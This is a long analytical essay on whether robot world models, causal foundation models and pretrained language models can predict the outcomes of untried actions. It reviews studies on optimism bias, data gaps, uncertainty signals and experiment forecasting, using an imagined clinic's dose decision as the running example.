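Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside several world models, attempting 16 tasks such as building a wall. Dreamer 4 handled 14 of them correctly, while the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model, handled five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that the player had not built. It apparently generated what recorded players usually do next, even though this player's commands were different.

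Most robotics datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so the usual continuation is success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting error "optimism bias" and define it as the share of failing actions for which the model predicts success. They took commands that had completed a task and altered them in six ways, such as halving the grip force or opening the hand halfway through a carry. They kept the starting image the same, and an automated judge decided whether the predicted video showed success.

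The 12 model configurations tested preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of failures, and nine preserved less than half. This share is 100% minus the optimism bias. Further training on successful demonstrations raised the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot model, from 14% to 92% task completion on normal commands, but reduced the share of failures it preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger version preserved only 12.8% with or without the extra training, so greater size didn't help here.

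The best score needs careful interpretation. Wan 2.1, the general video model that achieved it, received its actions as text that described the failure outright, for instance by mentioning that the robot releases its grip too early. The model may also have produced few false successes because it rarely produced a recognisable success at all. In a pilot study, human raters judged only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible.

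Yang and colleagues also assume that the altered commands would fail. Xu and colleagues tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and the robot still succeeded in 1,196 of 1,680 attempts. Even at the most severe setting, it succeeded in slightly more than half. The robots, tasks and settings differ, so these figures don't give an error rate for MiraBench, but some of the predictions it counted as "optimistic" may have been right.

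Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test by counting only failures they had confirmed by running the commands. They examined Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts future images along with a value for how well the task will go. On 484 confirmed failures, the released model gave a value above 0.5 in 79% of cases. Its average value was 0.601 for these failing commands and 0.603 for the original commands, which had succeeded. Its values also didn't separate the failures from the 1,196 altered runs that succeeded. The probability that a random success from these runs got a higher value than a random failure, known as the AUROC, was 0.497, which is about chance.

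The same thing happened with a physical robot arm moving a cup. Xu and colleagues used a second model, Ctrl-World, which predicts only video, after adapting it to the scene with successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 confirmed failures, its predicted final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since on 15 other failures, 13 predictions qualified as successes by this measure, while human raters who watched the videos counted eight. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report similar errors in a third model, especially when the robot narrowly misses the object.

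### Training on failures that somebody has run

Xu and colleagues' fix, CureWM (unrelated to the planning method CURE), adds failures from actual runs to the training data. They take a successful demonstration, alter its commands from some point on, and run the result. They keep both the runs that fail and those that still succeed, and continue training the released model on them with its original loss.

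A second short proof gives the reason for keeping the first part. Suppose the data contain two runs from the same situation, one a success and the other a failure. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its logarithmic loss on the pair is lowest when that probability is one half, and is then $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. Such pairs therefore penalise a network for ignoring the action, which ordinary demonstrations may not do.

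The table shows the results for Cosmos Policy on the 484 confirmed failures and the successful commands they were made from. The last two rows come from a shorter comparison with equal numbers of failures.

| Further training data | Failures valued above 0.5 | Mean value, failures | Mean value, successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 79% | 0.601 | 0.603 |
| Original data only | 80% | 0.602 | 0.605 |
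| Original data plus altered runs (CureWM) | 30% | 0.300 | 0.582 |
| 140 failures of the robot's own policy | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| 140 failures from altered runs | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

Training on the policy's own failures mostly lowered the model's values for both successes and failures. Training on the altered runs made the model much better at distinguishing the two. The shared first part may not fully explain the improvement, because the altered runs also differ from the policy's failures in type and timing.

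CureWM is only a partial repair. With it, the AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743, but the share of successful altered runs that the model marked as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. Three more models trained in the same way gave values above 0.5 to between 38% and 43% of the failures, compared with 30% for the model in the table. All four had the same training data, so the variation must come from the training process, which is one of the things that determine a model's predictions where the loss does not.

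A low rate of optimism can also be misleading. On another set of tasks, the released model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it gave a low value to over 99% of successes too. Training on the altered runs barely changed either figure.

Xu and colleagues also removed all the altered runs of one kind from the training data and tested the model on failures of that kind. This is close to hiding every record of some actions and then checking predictions of their results, which we can call a held-out-action test. When they left out early releases, the share of these failures with a high value still fell, from 89% to between 42% and 56% in one group and from 52% to 23% in another. When they left out tilted wrists, the share fell slightly in one group, from 83% to 75%, and rose in the other, from 58% to 70%. So the model learned something about some kinds of failure from the other kinds,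 but nobody could have predicted which ones. On the physical arm, training on failures with a cup did not measurably help with a cube.

The stated limits are substantial. Only 53 of the 484 test failures began from demonstrations absent from the model's original training data. The hardware tests covered one arm and two objects. Better predictions also didn't produce better control. In one simulated kitchen, a repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before the repair. The method also requires someone to carry out the failing commands, which is acceptable for dropping a plastic cup but not for giving the clinic's dose 10.

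Even a repaired model can go out of date. After Liu and colleagues added about 50 successes and 50 near misses per task to their training data, the model's videos showed the right outcome 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. They then trained a robot's policy inside the model. As the policy improved, it made new kinds of mistakes, so they ran it on the real robot and retrained the model on the results. After two rounds, the robot's success rates on two real tasks had risen by 37 and 27 percentage points. As a policy trained inside a world model changes, the model has to predict the results of different actions, and here only new trials kept those predictions accurate.

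### Where the data are thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that most hallucinations, which they define as predictions that look plausible but depart from what would really happen, come from gaps in the data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on about 20 million frames from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control, mazes and arcade games. They could check any prediction against the simulator for that task.

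They found three kinds of error. In the first, the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from training. In the second, the model ignores the action. They detected this by shuffling actions between clips and checking whether the error grew. In the third, a longer prediction includes an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after someone has scored.

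Maps of four tasks show the errors concentrated where the training data are sparse, especially at the edges of the region the recorded agents visited. The number of training frames for a task was barely better than chance at identifying the tasks with errors, with AUROCs of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for predictions worse than repeating the last frame. A measure of distance from the nearest data did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.73 respectively.

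To see whether new data would help, Hansen and Wang took ten tasks the model had never seen and collected 50 recordings of each in several ways. They then used the retrained model to plan actions. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118. The middle column compares predicted video with repeating the last frame.

| New recordings | Gain over repeating the last frame (dB) | Planning score |
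|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with high predicted error | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Every kind of recording made the predicted video much more accurate. But the model was worse for planning after training on recordings in which the agent did nothing than with no new recordings, perhaps because such recordings show what the new scenes look like but not what the controls do. The scores come from three attempts per task, so small differences between them mean little.

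The study supports the claim that prediction errors tend to occur where the training data has gaps, at least for a small model and simulated tasks. Its remedy is to try the missing actions, which was safe and easy in simulation. Without a simulator, an engineer can use the finding to decide what data to collect, but the data is still just as hard to collect.

### Does the model's own uncertainty give a warning?

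If nobody can try the action, it would help to know at least when a prediction is unreliable. Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need only the model itself:

- Turn the predicted frame into an image, compress it again, and measure how much it has changed.
- Measure how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of removing noise.
- Generate the prediction several times from different random noise and measure the spread.

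They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 unseen clips, each signal correlated at about 0.80 with the prediction error. The signals also identified tasks where the model ignored actions or predicted very poorly, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94. The first signal was also useful for choosing new data. The recordings of actions with high predicted error in the table above came from actions that it ranked highly, and they were more useful for planning than random ones.

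This is good evidence that uncertainty can be informative, but the 9,000 clips came from the 200 training tasks. A very crude measure, the amount of motion in a scene, identified poor predictions nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.93. For the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang retrained only the part of the model that predicts motion, using recordings of random actions. Predictions improved by about 1.2 dB, but the first signal rose from 3.8 to 4.2, which should have meant that they had got worse. The model's image compressor had not been trained on these scenes, and the signal probably reflected that more than any uncertainty about actions.

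The results for Cosmos Policy are more discouraging. The model's values, which forecast success rather than measure uncertainty, averaged 0.601 for altered commands that failed and 0.603 for the original, successful ones. If the values had reflected gaps in the model's knowledge, these averages might have differed noticeably. Before any repair, the values separated failures from successes quite well when the arm overshot the object (an AUROC of 0.88) but not at all when the grip was too weak (0.45), so an engineer who relied on them would have had no warning about the weak grip.

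World models may also make confident errors. Repeating a prediction with different noise measures the spread of the distribution the model has learned. If the model ignores the action, it will generate much the same successful video each time, so the spread will be small even when the prediction is wrong.

Ordinary statistics has the same problem. With a million patients, the clinic's logistic regression gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.961 to 0.964 for the recovery rate at dose 10. That interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes the logistic curve is right. In World B the curve is wrong, and the actual rate at dose 10 is 0.05.

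A common alternative is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can work when the models extrapolate differently. At dose 10, logistic regression gives 0.96 and copying the nearest recorded dose gives 0.60, a gap large enough to warrant caution. But ten logistic regressions trained on different samples of the clinic's patients would all give about 0.96, so the size of the disagreement depends on which models the clinic includes. Neither logistic regression nor copying the nearest dose gives a value close to 0.05.

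## The case that broad pretraining gets past the limit

Every model of the clinic so far has learned from the clinic's own records, which stop at dose 3. Large models now go through broad pretraining, in which they learn from text, images and video from an enormous number of sources before anyone uses them for a particular task. The escape view is that such a model can predict what an untried action would do without any untestable assumption about the task.

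The simplest argument for this view is that an action missing from one log is often present in another. If we pool the records of many sources, the logging policy of the pooled data is

$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\pi_k(a\mid x),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the logging policy of source $k$ and $w_k(x)$ is that source's share of the records for situation $x$. The sum is above zero as soon as one contributing source has taken the action. Suppose a second hospital gave dose 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen patients and 50 of them recovered. That is what we would expect in World B and all but impossible in World A. Nobody had to choose a curve or a Lipschitz constant to find this out.

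The clinic would still have to assume that the second hospital's patients resemble its own. A defender of the escape view can reasonably reply that this assumption, which looked untestable, is a generalisation that can be checked against past cases. The world's records include many pairs of hospitals that gave the same drug at the same dose, so a model can learn how often results carry over from one hospital to another, and for which kinds of drug they don't.

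The view can also partly handle the case of a drug that nobody has ever given at dose 10. Suppose pharmacologists have tested 200 related drugs at about three times their usual maximum dose, and 150 of them became toxic. If the clinic treats its own drug as a typical member of that family, the probability of World A is about 0.25. Dose 10 is the better choice only if that probability is above 0.60, so the clinic now has a reason to stay with dose 3.

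Text is an especially rich source of this knowledge because people write down what they did and what happened, including when they failed. Accident reports, repair manuals and customer complaints describe what happens when, for example, a grip is too weak or a dose is too high.

### An elephant on the road

The robotaxi company Waymo made the claim about as directly as anyone has when it announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The model generates simulated drives for training and testing the company's driving software. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of Waymo's sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

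Waymo says that most simulators in the industry learn only from driving data that a company has collected itself. It says Genie 3's pretraining lets engineers explore situations that its cars never observed in nearly 200 million driverless miles, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive with the car driving differently, for example to check whether it could safely have kept going where it had yielded.

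The announcement supports these claims with demonstrations. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that it included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

That matters because a demonstration can show that a simulated elephant looks like an elephant, but not that it reacts to a braking car as a real one would. There are plenty of videos of elephants, but presumably not of elephants reacting to a driverless car that brakes late. A model could still produce a convincing clip even if the car's behaviour had no effect on the elephant's. The robot models in the last section similarly generated successful grasps from commands that had failed.

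Waymo's examples mainly involve familiar actions in new situations, since the fleet has steered, braked and accelerated billions of times. This is the mildest form of "never tried", and Dreamer 4 gives some reason for optimism about it, because it predicted the effects of familiar keys fairly accurately in an unfamiliar part of Minecraft. An engineer could also check the replayed drives by finding pairs of recorded drives that began in nearly the same way but in which one car yielded and the other didn't. Given the start of the first drive and the second car's commands, the simulator should predict something close to the second drive.

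An inaccurate simulator can still help find faults. If the software hits a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate why, and they lose little if a real elephant would have stepped aside. A clean run is weaker evidence, because a real elephant may be harder to avoid.

### Learning how to experiment

Some theoretical results seem to favour the escape view. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments. Their agent dealt with systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The links and their strengths changed between episodes. In each episode, the agent first had five steps to set variables and watch the others respond. It was then told to maximise one particular variable.

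The agent learned only by imitating recorded episodes in which an expert set each variable once, used the responses to work out how the variables were linked, and then chose the best action. In every recorded episode, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever setting had produced the highest value so far.

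The agent exploited a causal link that was absent from all of its training data. Its design didn't help, since each variable had its own input and action, and nothing indicated that D worked like the others. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the agent also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, even when it had never seen that set of variables together. A 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text could learn similar strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

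But the agent didn't predict D's effect on E before trying it. It set D, saw E move, and used what it had seen. A forecast based on the recorded episodes before that step would, if anything, have been that E would stay put. Lampinen and colleagues are clear that the agent has to intervene, and found that watching the system without intervening was not enough at test time. The agent learned from its training how to find out an action's effects by trying it, and the clinic can use that method only if it is willing to give somebody dose 10.

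### Does competence imply a model of the action?

A second result seems to remove the need to try an action before predicting its consequences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices.

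Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most $n$ subgoals in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. The estimate $\hat P$ extracted from its choices then satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

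With $P=0.5$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075.

The extraction works by offering the agent bets. In the clinic, the agent chooses between two goals. The first is to give dose 10 to 100 patients and have at most $k$ recover, and the second is to do the same and have more than $k$ recover. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, so we can learn its choice without giving anyone the drug. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat the question for every $k$ from 0 to 100, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near the number of recoveries it should expect, about 96 in World A and 5 in World B.

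The theorem assumes that the agent is good at goals involving the action, so it can't show that an agent has a model of an action nobody has tried. Richens and colleagues define goals over combinations of states and actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) sets out the proof's goals explicitly, and they require the agent to take the action repeatedly and count the results. An agent that bets well on dose 10 contains a model of dose 10, but we can't infer that it bets well on dose 10 from an excellent record on doses 1, 2 and 3.

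The theorem has two other limits as support for risky decisions. It assumes the agent can reach every state from every other, which excludes irreversible harm. Its error bound is also loose for rare outcomes. If an action causes a disaster one time in a hundred, the same values of $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of about 0.015, so the extracted model could put the probability of disaster at zero. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random and environments they can only partly observe, but the proof for random agents relies on the same repeated bets.

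The theorem does lend the escape view some support, because it implies that a model that succeeds at many long tasks involving many different actions must encode a good deal of information about what those actions do, even if no one designed it to predict their effects. Experiments are needed to determine whether that information extends to actions outside those tasks.

### Predicting field experiments and laboratory results

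The obvious experiment is to describe a study to a language model without the result and ask it to predict what happened. This is a version of the held-out-action test, but it is hard to exclude a particular study from training data drawn from the internet. A high score may therefore mean that the model memorized the result, or that of a very similar study.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, on subjects including job training, school incentives and health insurance. One language model extracted 1,261 conclusions and wrote two false versions of each, one with the effect reversed and one with no effect. A second model, GPT-4o, read each experiment's design and tried to pick the true version. It was right 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step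 first.

Random guessing among three options, which is right a third of the time, is probably too low a baseline. Journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, so a guesser who never picked "no effect" might be right about half the time, and one who always guessed that the programme had worked might do better still. The test also covered only the direction of each effect, and Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from the 86 conclusions that contained them.

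GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, yet it was more accurate on papers published in 2024 than on those from any other year. This is some evidence that it wasn't simply recalling results, but economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so the model may have seen earlier versions of the 2024 papers. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking it the same question twenty times and checking whether the answers agree would not have exposed many of its errors.

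Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, guarded more carefully against leakage. They hired specialists to turn physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks, and switched off web search. The 15 models got between 14% and 26% right, while human experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the tasks, and the rest asked for a number within an acceptable range or a short explanation. Someone who guessed the multiple-choice answers at random and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%.

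The scores are so low that leaked answers can't have helped much. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, forecast new laboratory results as well as specialists did. That is notable, but both the models and the specialists were usually wrong. Newer models may well do better.

The experts were, however, much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models were also more accurate on tasks that the experts rated more feasible. So the models seem to predict best where established principles determine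 the outcome, but have trouble recognising those cases.

Background knowledge that the specialists supplied from earlier papers helped a little, raising accuracy by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy usually fell. The models did better if the notes included facts that they could already state when asked. Evidently, a model won't necessarily use a fact it learned in training when it makes a prediction.

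### Predicting changes to machine-learning systems

Machine-learning experiments make a cleaner test, because researchers can invent a change, ask for a prediction of its effect, and then run the experiment to get a result that has never been published. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight old competitions from the website Kaggle, with tasks such as classifying toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Three language models proposed 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half to make it worse. Excluding failed runs left 269 changes. Five models then predicted the new score from the program, its original score and the exact change to the code.

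The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the actual outcomes explained 49% of the variance in its predictions ($R^2=0.49$). For the weakest, Kimi K3, the figures were 69% and 13%. Performance also varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ was 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In one of the dog-breed experiments, it predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

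Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When they fitted a line to predictions against actual outcomes, the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an actual change of 2 went with a predicted change of about 1.2. I don't think this shows underestimation. Any well-calibrated but imperfect forecaster will produce a slope below 1 on this plot, because a sensible forecast leaves out the part of each outcome that nobody could foresee. For perfectly calibrated forecasts the slope equals $R^2$, which here is 0.49, lower than the 0.61 observed.

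Someone acting on a forecast needs the line fitted the other way, with the outcome as a function of the prediction. The product of the two slopes is $R^2$, so the second slope is $0.49/0.61$, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.80. For the other four models, the slope is between about 0.6 and 0.7. By this standard, all five models predicted changes that were too large. This agrees with earlier work, mentioned by Bansal and colleagues, in which language models overestimated the effects of social-science experiments.

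The exact changes were new, but all eight competitions have been public for years, and the study reports no test for memorisation. One change shows how hard it is to tell knowledge from reasoning. In a competition about predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, a model proposed adding a column with the giver's username, if known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. A giver's name is presumably on file mainly when somebody gave a pizza, so the column nearly reveals whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 could have inferred that from the column's name or read about it in old discussions of the competition.

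### What records of related experiments add

In that study the models had to rely on what they had absorbed in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much it helps to show a model records of related experiments. They assembled 2,653 records of their own experiments in nine settings. Most involve training a small language model from scratch, and the others involve teaching an existing model mathematics or making a model run faster. Because they had run every experiment themselves, a language model couldn't have memorized the results.

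Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from a proposed change, such as a different learning-rate schedule, using a description of the change and the environment. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted gains put the changes in the same order as the actual gains and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Two simple methods, nearest neighbours and ridge regression, provide a comparison using only the records. Nearest neighbours takes the median gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression fits a linear formula.

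| Where the records came from | Language model, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Language model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same environment | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Other environments | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Each figure is an average over five environments, but the two rows use different sets of five, so the meaningful comparison is within a row.

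In the first row, records raised the language model's score from 0.506 to 0.774. Without records, the language model did slightly worse on average than the two simple methods, both of which had no pretraining but used records of past experiments from the same laboratory bench. Pretraining and records together did far better than either alone.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from near-duplicates. If the records include a learning rate of 0.003, a model can predict the effect of 0.004 by assuming little more than that similar rates have similar effects. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe removing near-duplicates only for the second row. In one environment of the first row, nearest neighbours reached 0.78, which suggests that many of the test changes closely resembled changes in the records. In another, with only 34 records, nearest neighbours reached 0.29, but the language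 model still improved from 0.48 to 0.62. So near-duplicates probably account for some of the improvement, but not all of it.

The second row is a better test of the escape view. The model had no records from the environment being tested, and the records from the other environments excluded the tested changes and anything nearly identical. Its score still rose by 0.10 on average, although the 95% confidence interval for the improvement included zero in two of the five environments. The simple methods did much worse than the language model without records.

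An example involving Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training, shows why. Changes that involved Muon had helped in most of the other environments, so nearest neighbours predicted a gain of 0.018 for a variant of Muon in an environment called Nanochat. But Nanochat was already using Muon, and the variant produced a loss of 0.036. The language model, which had no records, had predicted a loss of 0.035. Its prediction apparently reflected knowledge about such methods, namely that this change would replace a good one while the other changes had replaced worse ones. On the escape view, pretraining supplies this kind of knowledge, which no measure of similarity between descriptions would have provided.

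The records improved the ranking of the predictions much more than their numerical accuracy. Across the five environments, the average error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122. But choosing what to try next depends on the ranking. When the model had to pick three candidates out of sixteen, records from other environments roughly halved the average gain it lost by missing the best one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared 13 language models in a single environment. The models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Much longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89. The records came from the same environment as the test, and near-duplicates of the tested changes may have helped, so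 the gap between records and reasoning could be smaller for changes unlike any in the records.

### Genes

Biologists have many interventions for such tests, because they can switch genes off or turn them up one at a time. They have trained what they call foundation models on measurements of gene activity in huge numbers of individual cells, partly in the hope of predicting the effect of altering a gene nobody has altered. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested several of these models and found that none consistently beat simple linear baselines. For two genes altered together, the most basic linear forecast is the sum of their separate effects.

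The models look better on tasks that don't involve altering genes. Their developers have reported leading results at recognising cell types, telling infected cells from healthy ones, and transferring cell labels from one species to another. Souza and Mehta (2026) dispute even these results in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*. They ran several foundation models and their own linear methods on the same splits of the data. The linear methods matched or beat the foundation models with a tiny fraction of the computation, including on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. This weakens the argument that a model that recognises cells so well must have learned how they work, though it doesn't show how well either approach would predict the effects of altering a gene.

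The large collections of cell data mostly record cells as researchers found them, so a collection can cover every tissue in the body and still contain almost no examples of what happens when someone switches off a particular gene. In the terms used for logged data, more untouched cells add nothing to the support. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that includes many accounts of experiments, which report what people did and what happened. The escape view is therefore stronger when it appeals to broad records of interventions than when it appeals to breadth alone.

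### Which untried actions the models predicted well

The successful predictions were mostly about actions similar to ones already tried. Engineers have written at length about changes like a new learning-rate schedule or an extra column of data, and a job-training programme in a new city is a familiar action in an unfamiliar situation. Models did much worse on recent laboratory science, where the outcome often depends on details that can't be settled from earlier papers. Specialists did no better than the models there.

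None of the tests covers a kind of action that no one has tried, such as surgery in a world that has only used drugs. A test like that would be hard to design, because a model trained on most of what people have written has read something about nearly every kind of action, and a truly new kind would have no result to check the prediction against.

Better models predicted more accurately even without records to consult. In the field experiments, accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose from 61% for GPT-3.5 to 75% for GPT-4o, and among the Kaggle forecasters the strongest model explained nearly four times as much variance as the weakest. Where researchers directly compared the two, relevant records helped more than a better model did. These results fit a modest version of the escape view, in which pretraining helps a model interpret evidence about neighbouring actions and identify when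 a neighbouring action is a misleading guide. They give less support to the idea that a large enough model can do without such evidence.

All these tests are also biased because they include only actions that somebody was willing to take, since otherwise there would be no result to compare with the prediction. Engineers run changes that can at worst waste a few hours of computing, and ethics committees approve trials that they expect to be safe. If nobody gives dose 10 because doctors fear it would kill the patient, dose 10 will never appear in a benchmark, and a model's 82% on Kaggle competitions is poor evidence of how well it would predict the result.

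## The case that pretraining only moves the assumptions

On the relocation view, pretraining moves the untestable assumptions behind a prediction into the choice of data, architecture and prior, but does not remove them. A model that predicts the results of new machine-learning experiments has still learned something useful from its training data, which is consistent with this view. The argument is the earlier comparison of World A and World B, with everything the model has learned from in place of one clinic's files.

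### Two worlds that agree on all the training data

Suppose a model is trained on every trial report, textbook and forum post ever written, and nobody has ever given the clinic's drug at dose 10. World A and World B can agree on every event behind those documents and still differ on what dose 10 does. The documents are then equally probable in both worlds, so they don't change the odds between the two.

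In the earlier example, 150 of 200 related drugs proved toxic at high doses, which suggested a probability of about 0.75 for World B. That figure also depends on a prior. The clinic's drug and the 200 related ones can each be either toxic or safe at high doses, so there are $2^{201}$ possible combinations. The 200 results rule out all but two, one in which the clinic's drug is toxic and one in which it is safe. The prior determines how probable each of these is.

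| Prior over the 201 drugs | Probability that the clinic's drug is toxic |
|---|---|
| Every combination is equally probable | 0.50 |
| All the drugs share one unknown rate of toxicity, and every rate is equally probable | 151/202 = 0.75 |
| The same, but with "toxic" and "safe" swapped for the clinic's drug | 51/202 = 0.25 |

The last prior is as contrived as "grue", and nearly everyone would choose the middle prior, but they would still have to decide which drugs count as related. Suppose 40 of the 200 drugs act on the same receptor as the clinic's drug, and only 10 of those 40 were toxic. Counting only these drugs gives a probability of 11/42, or 0.26. World A then has a probability of 0.74, above the 0.60 at which dose 10 becomes the better choice, so the clinic would reverse its decision without any new trial results.

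No one has to specify which drugs a large pretrained model should represent as similar. Its designers choose the training documents, and its architecture and training determine which drugs get similar internal representations.

The relocation view applies most strictly to actions that no source has taken. If another hospital has given dose 10, World A and World B would produce different training data, and the escape view's argument from pooled records applies.

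### Networks trained on invented worlds

Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model, so it is hard to prove much about it. Causal foundation models are a better test case. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes them as pretrained networks that estimate the effects of treatments in new datasets without further training. Many of them are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), whose designers write the prior as a computer program.

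One example is Do-PFN, which Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained on millions of simulated worlds. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a world at random from the prior. Each world is a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculates every variable from its causes and some random noise.
2. Run the equations to generate a table of records like those a passive observer would collect.
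3. Replace the equation that sets the treatment with a fixed value, which simulates an intervention, and run the world again to get an outcome.
4. Give the network the table, a person's characteristics and the fixed treatment, and have it predict a probability distribution for the outcome.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

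A user can then supply a real table and get a prediction immediately. Do-PFN is small by current standards, with 7.3 million parameters, and took two days to train on one graphics card.

This procedure approximates Bayesian inference because the loss is lowest when the network's forecast matches the frequency of each outcome across all the simulated worlds that could have produced the table. For example, suppose a designer builds a PFN for the clinic with only two worlds in the prior, World B with probability 0.9 and World A with probability 0.1. The simulated tables contain only doses 1, 2 and 3, so they look the same in both worlds. Over many such tables, the recovery rate at dose 10 is

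$$0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.96=0.141.$$

The network therefore learns to predict 0.141, as a Bayesian with the same prior would. If the designer swaps the two probabilities, the network learns to predict 0.869. A larger network or longer training would only bring the prediction closer to the number the designer's prior implies.

### Which priors lead to the right answer?

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ask in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* which priors make a PFN's estimates converge to the true effect. The lead author is not the Ma who worked on limited overlap. They call their framework CausalFM, and their main result concerns cases where the records fit several different effects.

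Suppose another clinic gives a drug to half its patients, and 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients recover. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.20. If the doctors gave it mainly to fitter patients, the same records could arise even if the drug had no effect. A PFN that gives these two explanations weights of 0.7 and 0.3 converges to an estimate of 0.14, which is wrong under either explanation.

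In the general version, an analyst states assumptions under which a formula $\bar Q$ recovers the true effect $Q$ from the distribution of the records. In the example, the assumption is that the groups are alike, and the formula is 0.60 − 0.40. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of worlds whose records are compatible with the assumptions but whose true effect differs from the formula's answer:

$$\mathcal Z=\{\text{worlds } S:\ Q(S)\neq \bar Q(\text{records of } S)\}.$$

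Ma and colleagues prove that if estimates converge to the true effect whenever the assumptions hold, the prior must give $\mathcal Z$ zero probability. The theorem requires that the effect be a linear quantity, such as an average, and that the errors in $\mathcal Z$ don't cancel. In the example, they would cancel if the prior gave equal weight to confounded worlds with effects of 0 and 0.40, because those average to 0.20.

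The remedy is to leave worlds where doctors favoured fitter patients out of the prior. The estimate then converges to 0.20, which is right if the groups are alike. If the doctors did favour fitter patients, the estimate still converges to 0.20, and the network cannot represent that possibility. Ma and colleagues say that users must choose the assumptions from knowledge of their field, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis if the assumptions are in doubt.

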